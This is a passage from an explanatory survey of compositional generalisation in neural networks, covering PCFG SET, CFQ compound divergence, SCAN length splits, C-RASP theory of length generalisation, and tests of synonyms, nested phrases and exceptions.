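SCAN's grammar has no recursion, so its commands can't be nested arbitrarily deep. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes and colleagues use PCFG SET, a dataset with deeper nesting, named after the probabilistic context-free grammar that generates it. Each input is a series of functions applied to strings of symbols, and the correct output is the resulting string. Six functions take one string and four take two.

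| Function | Example input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| copy | copy A B C D | A B C D |
| reverse | reverse A B C D | D C B A |
| shift | shift A B C D | B C D A |
| swap | swap A B C D | D B C A |
| repeat | repeat A B C D | A B C D A B C D |
| echo | echo A B C D | A B C D D |
| append | append A B , C D | A B C D |
| prepend | prepend A B , C D | C D A B |
| remove_first | remove_first A B , C D | C D |
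| remove_second | remove_second A B , C D | A B |

In the input "append swap F G H , repeat I J", the function "append" takes two strings, so one has to work out both arguments before applying it.

1. "swap F G H" exchanges the first and last symbols and gives H G F.
2. "repeat I J" gives I J I J.
3. "append" puts the second result after the first, which gives H G F I J I J.

Hupkes and colleagues generated about 100,000 examples and adjusted the grammar so that the inputs resembled English sentences in length and depth of nesting. They used 520 symbols and never gave a function the same string of symbols twice, to make memorisation less useful. They then trained a recurrent network, a convolutional network (which combines neighbouring symbols step by step) and a Transformer, all from scratch.

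For the systematicity test, the training set excluded every input in which any of four chosen pairs of functions occurred side by side. A training input could still contain both functions of a pair if another function stood between them. The worked example contains "append swap", one of the four pairs, so it could appear only in the test set. The training set had 82,000 examples and the test set had 10,000.

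| Test | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| All four new pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| swap repeat | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| append remove_second | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| repeat remove_second | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| append swap | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

All three networks did worse on the new pairs, although none failed as badly as the recurrent networks had on "jump". But the tests are hardly comparable, because ten functions form 100 ordered pairs, and removing four pairs still leaves the networks plenty of practice combining each function with others.

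The drop surprised Hupkes and colleagues, because the ordinary test already requires a network to apply functions to new strings. They offer two explanations. Removing the pairs made the functions in them slightly rarer in training, so the networks may have learned those functions less well. Alternatively, the networks may have learned some pairs as single units. A network that often sees "repeat copy", for example, could learn one operation for the whole phrase instead of applying "copy" and then "repeat". This would work on the ordinary test, where every pair is familiar, but fail on a pair that never occurred in training. They find more support for this second explanation in another test, on nested phrases.

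Part of the drop may also come from harder test inputs. Every input in the systematicity test contains at least two functions, whereas the ordinary test includes inputs with only one, and all three networks got those right. Two of the four pairs also include "repeat", one of the more difficult functions because it doubles the output's length. To separate these effects, one could compare the scores with those of a network whose training included all the pairs, using inputs with the same length and functions.

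### Measuring how new the combinations are

Lake and Baroni, Loula and colleagues, and Hupkes and colleagues all chose by hand which combinations to leave out of training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019), Keysers, Schärli and colleagues instead calculated how much the combinations in the test set differed from those in the training set, and used the result to construct the split.

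Keysers and colleagues call the basic elements of a question atoms and the combinations of them compounds. Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?". The test questions could then be "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?". Both sets contain the same names, verbs and question patterns, but in different combinations. In Keysers and colleagues' view, a good test keeps the frequencies of the atoms as similar as possible across the two sets and makes the frequencies of the compounds as different as possible. If the atom frequencies differed, a low score might only show that some words were rare in training.

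Let p_k be the relative frequency of item k in the training set and q_k its relative frequency in the test set. The divergence between the two sets is

D = 1 − Σ_k p_k^a q_k^(1−a)

The divergence is 0 if the training and test frequencies are identical and 1 if the two sets have no items in common. Keysers and colleagues set the parameter a to 0.5 for atoms and to 0.1 for compounds. Suppose there are only two items, with frequencies (0.9, 0.1) in training and (0.1, 0.9) in the test.

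With a = 0.5: D = 1 − (√(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9)) = 1 − (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.4

With a = 0.1: D = 1 − (0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9) ≈ 1 − (0.125 + 0.722) ≈ 0.15

The same change in frequencies produces a much smaller divergence among compounds than among atoms. Removing the second item from training, so that the training frequencies are (1, 0), raises the divergence from 0.4 to 0.68 with a = 0.5, and from 0.15 to 0.87 with a = 0.1. The low value of a thus makes the measure depend mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. This suits a test of recombination, since a model that has seen a combination even rarely may have learned it as a whole.

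Calculating the divergence requires knowing how each example was put together. Keysers and colleagues therefore used 443 rules to generate their dataset, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ), and recorded which rules produced each example. The rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules within an example are the compounds. CFQ has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people and companies behind them. The model must turn each question into a query for Freebase, a public database. A simple question is "Was M0 a screenwriter", where M0 stands for a name. A more complicated one asks whether a film was "produced, directed, and written by a film editor" who worked for two named organisations.

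An algorithm then builds the split by adding examples to the training or test set one at a time, choosing them to raise the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at or below 0.02. It reached a compound divergence of about 0.7 on CFQ, compared with 0 for a random split, and about 0.74 on SCAN. Keysers and colleagues made three such splits of each dataset and trained three networks from scratch on each split. One of the networks, the Universal Transformer, is a Transformer variant that applies the same layer repeatedly.

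| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, high divergence | SCAN, random | SCAN, high divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

The CFQ networks trained on about 96,000 examples, so a shortage of data does not obviously explain their errors. On the split that Keysers and colleagues examined most closely, the most common error was to leave out part of the question. For example, one question asked which spouse of a film producer had executive produced and edited three films, and the best network left out the executive producing in its query.

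They also made splits with intermediate divergences and found that accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Across splits of CFQ, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples accounted for only 11% to 22%. This is good evidence that compound divergence captures something that made the task difficult for these networks. However, the training queries in the high-divergence splits were on average about 16% to 27% shorter than the test queries, depending on the split, so these splits also test length generalisation to some extent.

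An average over three splits can also hide large differences. On the first high-divergence split of CFQ, the networks scored between 29% and 37%, so their scores on the other two must have been much lower than the averages in the table. Splits with almost the same divergence can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

How researchers choose a network's settings, such as its size, also affects what the score means. Keysers and colleagues chose theirs using a random split. If they had tuned them on examples from the high-divergence test distribution, the settings would have reflected information about the new combinations, and the test would have measured how well researchers can prepare a network for one known shift.

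The method's main limitation is that it requires knowing the rules behind each example. Researchers can record these rules when they generate the data, but ordinary text has no agreed list of atoms and compounds. Keysers and colleagues judged that consistent annotation would be hard to obtain even for a set of partly generated questions from an earlier project.

### Where newer models stand

Researchers still train models on these datasets, and a central question is now how the variety of the training data affects generalisation. Loula and colleagues had found that adding one more verb with "around right" could raise accuracy from near zero to near perfect. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) reports a similar effect for Transformers. Adding more varied constructions to the training data raised accuracy on a structural task from COGS from about 2% to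 above 90%. The paper then adds new words and constructions to SCAN to study which kinds of variety help. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (2026), models trained on a smaller share of SCAN's distinct commands did worse on new combinations, even though commands were repeated to give every model 100,000 training examples.

These results weaken the view that a Transformer can't learn to recombine, but they leave Fodor and Pylyshyn's point largely intact, because the ability depended on the data and did not follow from the architecture. Work on other training methods also uses these tests. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) uses SCAN, COGS and the high-divergence splits of CFQ to compare reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, and *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*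 (2026) uses the "jump" split to check its replication of an earlier model.

Prompting a pretrained model is quite a different test, because its training data contained English verbs and words like "twice" many times. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models 1,000 SCAN items, with 5 to 8 solved commands in each prompt. They also used MiniSCAN, a similar task with invented words and 14 solved examples per prompt. The table shows how often seven of the models gave exactly the right answer without written reasoning.

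| Model | SCAN | MiniSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.1% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.9% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 88.1% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.4% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 68.4% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9% | 1.1% |
| Average of all 16 | 62.8% | 20.9% |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks models to reason in writing before they answer, lowered the average slightly, to 60.0% on SCAN and 17.2% on MiniSCAN.

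The best SCAN scores are far above the 1.2% that the first recurrent networks tested scored on "jump", but they measure something different. No word in the prompt was new to the models. SCAN has also been public since 2018, and Zheng and colleagues note that the models may have been trained on it.

MiniSCAN is closer to the original question, and its words are invented, so knowing English doesn't help. In one prompt that Zheng and colleagues print, "throds" appears among the solved examples only on its own, with the output "gloiark". Other examples show that "glaently" repeats the preceding word three times. The model then has to interpret a longer sequence that includes "throds glaently", which makes this a small version of the "jump" test.

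Still, we can't attribute the whole gap between the two columns to prior knowledge of SCAN, because in MiniSCAN the model also has to work out from 14 examples what words like "glaently" do. In a separate experiment with six models, Zheng and colleagues asked for the rules in one prompt, and in another gave the correct rules and asked for the answer. The models were better at applying the rules than at finding them. A low MiniSCAN score may therefore reflect difficulty finding the rules more than difficulty recombining known ones.

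Larger models scored much higher. Between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 84.4% on SCAN and from 1.1% to 33.3% on MiniSCAN. None of the 16 models is newer than early 2025, and Zheng and colleagues excluded models trained for long reasoning from the SCAN experiments because these can't answer directly. Current models may well do much better on both tasks.

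## Can a model handle inputs longer or deeper than those it was trained on?

Someone who understands "the cat that chased the mouse" can usually understand "the cat that chased the mouse that ate the cheese". Linguists call this open-endedness "productivity". In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes and colleagues trace the idea to Wilhelm von Humboldt, who wrote that language "makes infinite use of finite means". Memory is limited, so speakers must have some procedure for building ever longer sentences from what they have stored. Researchers who test models for productivity often call it length generalisation.

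Productivity and systematicity both require recombining known parts, but a model may have one without the other. For example, a model that can combine any verb with any modifier may still lose track of its position in a long output, and one that can count brackets in strings of any length may be unable to use a new verb in a familiar construction. Productivity is also more controversial than systematicity as a claim about people, because experimenters can check whether people understand new combinations of words they know, but nobody can prove that a language contains infinitely many sentences.

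### SCAN's length split

Lake and Baroni also split the SCAN commands by the number of actions in the correct output. The training set has all 16,990 commands that require up to 22 actions, and the test set has the other 3,920, which require 24 to 48. They counted actions because the commands never exceed nine words, and a short command can require many actions ("jump around left thrice" requires 24).

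The best network for this split, which had a single layer of 50 units, scored 20.8%. The network that had done best across all the experiments scored 13.8%. Nearly all of its successes were at the shortest test lengths, and its accuracy dropped sharply between 25 and 26 actions. It also succeeded only on commands of eight or nine words, the only commands that had produced outputs of 20 or more actions in training, so it generalised only to the test items most similar to its training data.

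This split tests new combinations of phrases as well as length. For example, "jump around left twice and walk opposite right thrice" requires 16 + 9 = 25 actions. Any command that joins these two kinds of phrase and uses verbs such as "jump" and "walk" is just as long, so the network never saw the combination in training.

A network ends its output by producing an end symbol, and after training on short outputs it may produce this symbol too early. To measure the effect, Lake and Baroni told the networks the correct output length. The best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, but the other network's rose only from 13.8% to 23.6%. Even when given the length, the best network's accuracy fell from about 96% on outputs of 24 actions to 23% on outputs of 48.

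### Deeper nesting in PCFG SET

In the PCFG SET task, each input applies a series of functions to strings of symbols. Hupkes and colleagues trained networks on 81,000 inputs with at most eight functions and tested them on 11,000 inputs with nine or more. The test inputs were on average about twice as long and twice as deeply nested as the training inputs.

| Network | Ordinary test | Nine or more functions | Wrong outputs that were part of the correct one |
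|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.79 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Convolutional | 0.85 | 0.31 | 6% |
| Transformer | 0.92 | 0.50 | 8% |

The last column is a check for early stopping, because an output that is correct until it cuts off is part of the correct output. Early stopping alone explains only a minority of the errors by this measure, which excludes outputs that stop early and also contain another mistake.

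Long inputs are harder even for a network trained on them, because they give it more chances to make an error and are more likely to include a difficult function such as "repeat". To separate this difficulty from a failure to extrapolate, Hupkes and colleagues compared networks trained only on inputs with up to eight functions against networks trained on the ordinary dataset, which has about as many examples but includes long inputs. The networks trained only on the shorter inputs did worse at almost every length and depth. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that all three networks have trouble extrapolating.

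The evidence of a failure to generalise is clearest for the Transformer, which did worse than its ordinarily trained counterpart at every number of functions. The recurrent and convolutional networks did about as well as theirs. The number of functions is the fairest basis for comparison because a 20-symbol input in the productivity test contains at least nine functions, while an ordinary input of that length usually contains fewer. Much of the other two networks' low scores may therefore come from inputs that would have been hard for them even with ordinary training.

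### Position and training time

A Transformer's attention mechanism compares tokens without regard to their order, so developers usually add information about position. One method, absolute position encoding, gives each position its own learned vector. If no training input has more than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 is never trained. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang et al., 2024) avoids this by starting each training input at a random position, so that a 20-token input may occupy positions 1 to 20 or 97 to 116. This trains all the vectors, but a longer input still contains pairs of tokens further apart than any in training.

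Another option is to leave out the position vectors. The model still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Huang and colleagues note that earlier experiments found this simple option hard to beat.

*Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026) reports that Transformers got worse at handling inputs beyond their training length when training continued for too long. With weight decay, which keeps shrinking the parameters during training, performance on long texts peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 training steps and then declined. Without weight decay, performance reached a higher peak at 44,000 steps but still declined afterwards. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem.

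### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

A Transformer may handle much longer inputs than it was trained on in one task but fail to do so in another, even with the same architecture and training method. The leading theory of this difference uses C-RASP, a small programming language without loops whose operations resemble what attention can do. A C-RASP program can count the earlier positions where a condition holds, add, subtract and compare counts, and combine the yes-or-no results. Some versions can also use simple facts about position, such as whether one token directly follows another.

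A single short C-RASP program can check whether the brackets balance in a string of any length. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening ones. The string is balanced if the result is never negative and ends at zero. In "())(", the results are 1, 0, −1 and 0, so the program rejects the string.

C-RASP cannot express parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an even number of ones. A C-RASP program can count the ones but has no general way to tell whether the count is even. A program that compared the count with 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 50 would be right on every string of up to 50 digits but wrong on a string of 52 ones. C-RASP also cannot express adding numbers of any length or copying strings with repeated parts. It can express copying a string without repeats, because a program can find the one earlier occurrence of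 the current symbol and output whatever came after it.

Huang and colleagues prove that, under an idealised model of learning, Transformers generalise to longer inputs on C-RASP tasks.

1. It considers all Transformers that accept inputs of up to n tokens.
2. It keeps those that give the correct output f for every input of up to n/2 tokens.
3. From these it chooses a Transformer Tₙ that is almost as simple as possible.

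If R measures complexity, the third step requires

R(Tₙ) ≤ 1/n + inf R(T)

where the infimum (the greatest lower bound) is over the Transformers that passed the second step. R increases with the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the parameters, among other things. It also penalises attention that depends only on how far apart two positions are, since such attention could misfire at distances not seen in training.

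By the theorem, if a C-RASP program computes f, then from some n onwards Tₙ is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, which is twice the training length. This is because the limit on complexity leaves only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, so once the training data include all those lengths, only correct algorithms remain.

The idealised learner is given every short input, fits them all perfectly and looks for the simplest solution, whereas real training uses a sample and adjusts parameters step by step. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that no algorithm can calculate a sufficient length from the size of the program, even for programs that correspond to two-layer Transformers. For Transformers with fixed numerical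 precision, like those that run on actual computers, a sufficient length can be calculated, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

The prediction that models will fail on tasks outside C-RASP is less firmly established than the guarantee that they will succeed on tasks inside it. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) explains that a Transformer can represent tasks outside C-RASP, but needs more or larger parameters as the inputs get longer. If training favours simple solutions, it will probably settle on one that works only for the training lengths. Addition shows that failure is not inevitable. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues cite experiments from 2021 in which models trained on 15-digit numbers could not add 20-digit ones, regardless of model size, but training on 30 digits allowed generalisation to 60.

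### Tests of the C-RASP predictions

Huang and colleagues trained small Transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The tasks were eight algorithmic problems and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. The Transformers generalised on the 13 languages for which the researchers found C-RASP programs, and failed on the four for which they proved that no such program exists.

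Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*. They developed an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP and used it to classify 125 languages. They trained Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond the training length on languages inside C-RASP but fell quickly on the others. Ten times as much training data didn't change this pattern. They found the same with 50 more deeply nested languages, training on strings of up to 200 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500.

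These experiments show what the architecture can learn in favourable conditions. For each language, Yang, Veseli and colleagues chose the network settings that did best on the longest test strings, and their main results are for the best training run. Averages over five runs show the same division, but only for runs that were perfect at the training lengths. They also removed position encodings and put a separator between symbols to match the theory's assumptions. They did not test pretrained language models, because those models' results depend heavily on the prompt and the training data.

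### Writing out intermediate steps

A model that writes out intermediate steps can break a long problem into short ones. But longer problems need more steps, so the model may have to write more of them than it did in training.

The right intermediate steps can help a model with tasks such as parity, which is deciding whether an input has an even or odd number of ones. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that alternates between writing "even" and "odd", starting with "even", until it has written one more word than there are ones in the input. The last word is the answer. For 1101, which has three ones, it writes "even, odd, even, odd". Each step requires only looking at the previous word and comparing the number of words written with the number of ones, which C-RASP can do.

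However, Kraus and colleagues prove that if the vocabulary is fixed, C-RASP programs with written steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, a class of problems that highly parallel circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages. Earlier work had shown that a Transformer with written steps can in principle carry out any computation, but for problems outside TC⁰, the theory doesn't guarantee that the steps will extend to longer inputs.

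Most of the difficulty comes from two operations, copying and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times. To help with copying, Kraus and colleagues give each item a unique label, called a signpost. To help with finding the most recent value, they have the model record changes instead of values. If a variable starts at 0 and the record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the variable must now be 1. The model can work this out by comparing counts, without finding the latest entry. Kraus and colleagues prove, under an idealised learning model similar to the one above, that written steps of this kind extend to any computation if the supply of signposts can grow with the problem.

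The experiments tested Transformers on problems of up to length 60 after training them on problems of up to length 30. On parity, the network that recorded changes remained accurate up to double the training length, while one with ordinary written steps failed. On a task that requires tracking the order of five objects, networks with signposts generalised to 1.7 times the training length, and adding records of changes improved the results further. These scores come from the best three training runs, chosen on a validation set that included longer problems. Signposts in the prompt also generally helped three pretrained models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B. This is weaker evidence of length generalisation, because nobody outside the companies that trained these models knows the lengths of all the similar problems in their training data.

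Written steps can also make results worse. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, fine-tuned pretrained models to judge whether statements in propositional logic are true. One group of models learned to write a proof before answering, and the other to answer directly. The training statements had proofs of up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones. The models that wrote proofs generally did better on sets with varied statements and fairly short proofs, but they did worse on the narrower sets. The largest gap, about 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model, was on statements of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole contains at least two pigeons), whose proofs can be extremely long.

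The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer ordinary errors, but failure to stop was a serious problem for them. This affects the comparison, because a model that guesses "true" or "false" is sometimes right, while one that never finishes its proof always scores zero. The models also learned from proofs generated by a fixed search procedure, so the results may not apply to models that develop their own style of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

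A developer can sometimes avoid long segments of reasoning by having the model summarise its progress and continue from the summary. In Sudoku experiments in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the total reasoning grew by orders of magnitude while each segment stayed close to its training length. The paper describes this as much easier than length generalisation, because the model never has to process a segment much longer than those it was trained on.

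### Reinforcement learning on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to predict each token of the correct output, given the correct tokens before it, but never scores a complete output that the model has produced itself. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, published in May 2026, Xiyan Fu and Wei Liu tested whether using reinforcement learning to score complete outputs helps. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B some supervised fine-tuning first, because reinforcement learning alone was unstable.

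For each training input, the model produces eight outputs, each of which receives a reward r. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each output is than the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight rewards. Training makes outputs with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable.

Fu and Liu compare two rewards. The binary reward is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise. The composite reward gives partial credit, with a weight of 0.1 for including the right basic elements and 0.2 for having them in the right pattern. If the correct output is JUMP JUMP LTURN and the model outputs JUMP LTURN LTURN, the binary reward is 0. The composite reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2/3 ≈ 0.23, because JUMP and LTURN are both present and the pattern matches at two of the three positions.

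The table shows exact-match accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs. In GeoQuery, the model turns questions about geography into database queries. The CFQ figures are averages over the three high-divergence splits.

| Test | Llama, supervised | Llama, binary | Llama, composite | Qwen, supervised | Qwen, binary | Qwen, composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length | 11.88 | 18.49 | 23.44 | 18.41 | 22.68 | 21.81 |
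| SCAN, "turn left" | 69.03 | 71.52 | 70.74 | 78.06 | 79.13 | 78.76 |
| COGS | 81.12 | 83.90 | 82.88 | 82.09 | 83.23 | 83.15 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.36 | 52.48 | 52.07 | 73.65 | 75.27 | 77.90 |
| GeoQuery, length | 43.21 | 45.92 | 46.17 | 28.21 | 32.14 | 33.76 |
| CFQ | 81.10 | 83.08 | 83.90 | 78.72 | 80.50 | 80.78 |

Reinforcement learning improved every score, and Fu and Liu find that the gains were generally larger on the length splits. With the binary reward, for example, Qwen gained about 4 points on each of the two length splits and less than 2 on every other test. Llama gained most on SCAN's length split, but its gain on GeoQuery's length split was less than 3 points (about eight of the 280 test questions), not much more than on the other tests. The reward used made little difference except on SCAN's length split, where the composite reward gave Llama an extra 5 points.

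Scores differ more between the rows than between training methods. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama scored 81% on CFQ, where the main difficulty is new combinations, but only 12% on SCAN's length split. The small recurrent network from 2018 scored higher on that split, at 20.8%, even though Llama had been pretrained on a huge amount of text.

Fu and Liu let Llama try each command in SCAN's length split ten times. At least one answer was correct for 23.8% of the commands after supervised fine-tuning and for 24.4% after reinforcement learning with the composite reward. With a single try, the figures were 11.0% and 23.9%. Reinforcement learning thus hardly increased the number of commands the model could solve, but made it much more likely to solve them in a single try. The improvement was largest for outputs of 24 to 26 actions, just beyond the training maximum of 22, and accuracy still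 declined for longer outputs.

Fu and Liu also examined the model's wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery. After supervised fine-tuning, these answers contained more three-token sequences that were common in the training data, which suggests that the model was defaulting to familiar fragments. Reinforcement learning reduced this tendency.

With the composite reward, Llama's outputs on SCAN's length split matched the correct pattern at 92% of positions on average, but only 23% were entirely correct. Either stopping early or making a few scattered mistakes in each long output could produce this result. For example, an output that gets the first 22 of 24 actions right and then stops matches at 92% of positions.

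## How does a model treat synonyms, nested phrases and exceptions?

*Compositionality decomposed* covers three facets of compositionality besides systematicity and productivity: how a model treats synonyms (substitutivity), nested phrases (localism) and exceptions to rules (overgeneralisation).

### Substitution and local composition in philosophy

Substitutivity comes from philosophical logic. If two expressions have the same meaning, exchanging one for the other should not change the meaning of a sentence that contains them. The logician Gottlob Frege held a version of this for reference, the thing an expression stands for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) explains. "Cicero" and "Tully" refer to the same Roman, so "Cicero conquered Gaul" and "Tully conquered Gaul" must both be true or both be false. (They are false, since it was Caesar.)

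Belief reports are a difficult case for synonyms. In *Compositionality II*, Pagin and Westerståhl compare "John believes that Fred is a child doctor" with "John believes that Fred is a pediatrician". The two terms are synonyms, but the first sentence may be true and the second false if John thinks that only some child doctors are pediatricians. They don't consider this decisive, because the sentence's meaning depends on what the speaker means by "pediatrician", not on what John would mean by it.

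Localism is a stricter form of compositionality, in which the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its immediate parts and the rule that joins them. Suppose "biblioklepts" means the same as "book thieves". Local composition then requires "Biblioklepts steal" to mean the same as "Book thieves steal". Global composition allows a difference, because the meaning of the whole may also depend on the separate words inside "book thieves".

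### The consistency score

For synonyms and nested phrases, Hupkes and colleagues compare two outputs of the same model with each other instead of with the correct output. If x is an input, x′ is the altered version and M is the model, the consistency score over N pairs is

C = (1/N) Σ 1[M(x) = M(x′)]

The bracket counts 1 if the two outputs match in full and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy would mix up how well the model does the task with whether it treats the two inputs alike. A model that makes the same mistake with a word and its synonym treats them as synonyms, but its accuracy on both is zero. A model can also be equally accurate on the original and altered inputs without treating them alike. If it gets 80% of each right, its outputs may differ for up to 40% of the pairs, because its errors can fall on different items.

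Some researchers still compare accuracies. Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, multiplies the accuracy on the original yes-or-no questions by 1 − 2d, where d is the drop in accuracy on the altered ones. A model whose accuracy falls from 0.9 to 0.8 scores (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 0.72. This avoids a weakness of the consistency score, which is a perfect 1 for a model that gives the same output for every input.

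### Synonyms in PCFG SET

Hupkes and colleagues invented synonyms for four of the functions in PCFG SET, their string-editing task. For example, "swap_syn" does exactly what "swap" does. In one version of the training data, they replaced half the occurrences of each of these functions with its synonym, so the two words were equally common and appeared in similar inputs. In a harder version, the synonyms appeared in only 0.1% of the training examples, and always as the only function in the input.

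They also measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between a network's input vectors for the two words.

| Measure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, equally common synonyms | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Distance between these synonyms | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Consistency, synonyms seen only in simple inputs | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Distance between these synonyms | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
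| Distance to other functions, for comparison | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.78 |

In the harder version, as in SCAN's "jump" split, the network sees a new word only on its own and then has to use it in longer inputs. The Transformer may have reached its high score of 0.90 by recognising that the words are synonyms, or by learning each word separately and giving the correct output both times.

To tell these apart, Hupkes and colleagues looked only at pairs with at least one wrong output, because a network that treats two words as the same should also make the same mistakes with them. The outputs matched in 34% of these pairs for the Transformer, 14% for the recurrent network and 9% for the convolutional one. Most of the Transformer's consistency therefore came from correct answers, so its high score is better evidence that it can learn a word from a few simple examples than that it recognises synonyms.

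### Nested phrases in PCFG SET

To test localism, Hupkes and colleagues made each network process the innermost phrase of an input first and work outwards, feeding its output from each step into the next. The procedure for "echo append C , prepend B , A" is as follows.

1. The network receives "prepend B , A". The correct output is A B.
2. It receives "append C , A B". The correct output is C A B.
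3. It receives "echo C A B". The correct output is C A B B.

They then compared the last output with the one the same network gave when it received the whole input at once. The two outputs matched for 46% of inputs with the recurrent network, 54% with the Transformer and 59% with the convolutional network, whose architecture combines neighbouring symbols first.

In a manual check of 300 failures, most involved strings of more than five symbols, and five was the maximum that any function had received directly in training. A network might handle "reverse echo A B C D E" but not "reverse A B C D E E". Both have the same correct output, so the network can't be failing because it is unable to produce that output. Hupkes and colleagues suspect that the network had learned "reverse echo" as a single operation, which would also help explain why the networks did badly on new pairs of functions.

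In a follow-up test, the models applied single functions to longer and longer strings. The recurrent network's accuracy fell to zero at six symbols. The Transformer still got some strings right at up to nine symbols, and the convolutional network at up to 12 or 13. This suggests that the recurrent network had learned how to reverse strings of familiar lengths, but not "reverse" as a general operation.

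The localism scores are hard to interpret because working from the inside out often produces out-of-distribution inputs, whose strings are too long. A network that composes meanings locally inside its layers, but has never learned to read a six-symbol string, would get a low score. The procedure also takes five steps on average, and a mistake at any of them can change the final output.

### Exceptions in PCFG SET

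Linguists and psychologists have long argued over whether children's errors such as "goed" show that the mind contains symbolic rules. In the 1980s the dispute spread to neural networks trained on English verbs.

Hupkes and colleagues created exceptions in PCFG SET by giving four pairs of functions a different meaning whenever they occurred together in the training data. By the usual rules, "echo remove_first A , B C" gives B C C, but in the altered data the correct output was A B C. Exceptions made up 0.1% of the occurrences of the less common function in each pair. During training, the researchers tracked how often each network's output for these exceptions followed the usual rules. This share peaked at 0.68 for the recurrent network, 0.79 for the convolutional one and 0.88 for the Transformer.

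The convolutional network and the Transformer first applied the rule and then gradually switched to the exceptional output. The recurrent network also stopped applying the rule, but often produced an output that was neither regular nor exceptional.

These results depend heavily on how common the exceptions are. When Hupkes and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.01%, the Transformer and the recurrent network were still applying the rule to the exceptions when training ended, and only the convolutional network had learned some of them. At 0.5%, the networks hardly overgeneralised. They may still have learned the rule, but seen enough exceptions to learn those just as early.

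A good learner has to acquire both the rule and its exceptions, so a higher peak is not necessarily better. Hupkes and colleagues did not tune the networks' settings, and they warn against reading the scores as general facts about the three architectures.

### Idioms and the limits of strict composition

Strict local composition always gives the right answer in PCFG SET, which contains no idioms or ambiguous words, but it often fails in English. The "dates" in "She hated bananas and she liked dates" are fruit, which a reader can only tell from the rest of the sentence. "Kick the bucket" can mean "die", which doesn't follow from the usual meanings of "kick" and "bucket".

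Pagin and Westerståhl argue that idioms need not refute compositionality in its general form, since a dictionary could list "kick the bucket" as a single item with its own meaning. Other idioms, such as "pull strings", behave more like ordinary phrases. "Pull strings" keeps its idiomatic meaning in the passive, as in "Strings were pulled to secure Henry his position", whereas "The bucket was kicked by John" can only be about a bucket. Under either analysis, a model that always composes literally will misunderstand idioms, so a test on real language can't simply reward the most local behaviour.

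### Synonyms and idioms in translation

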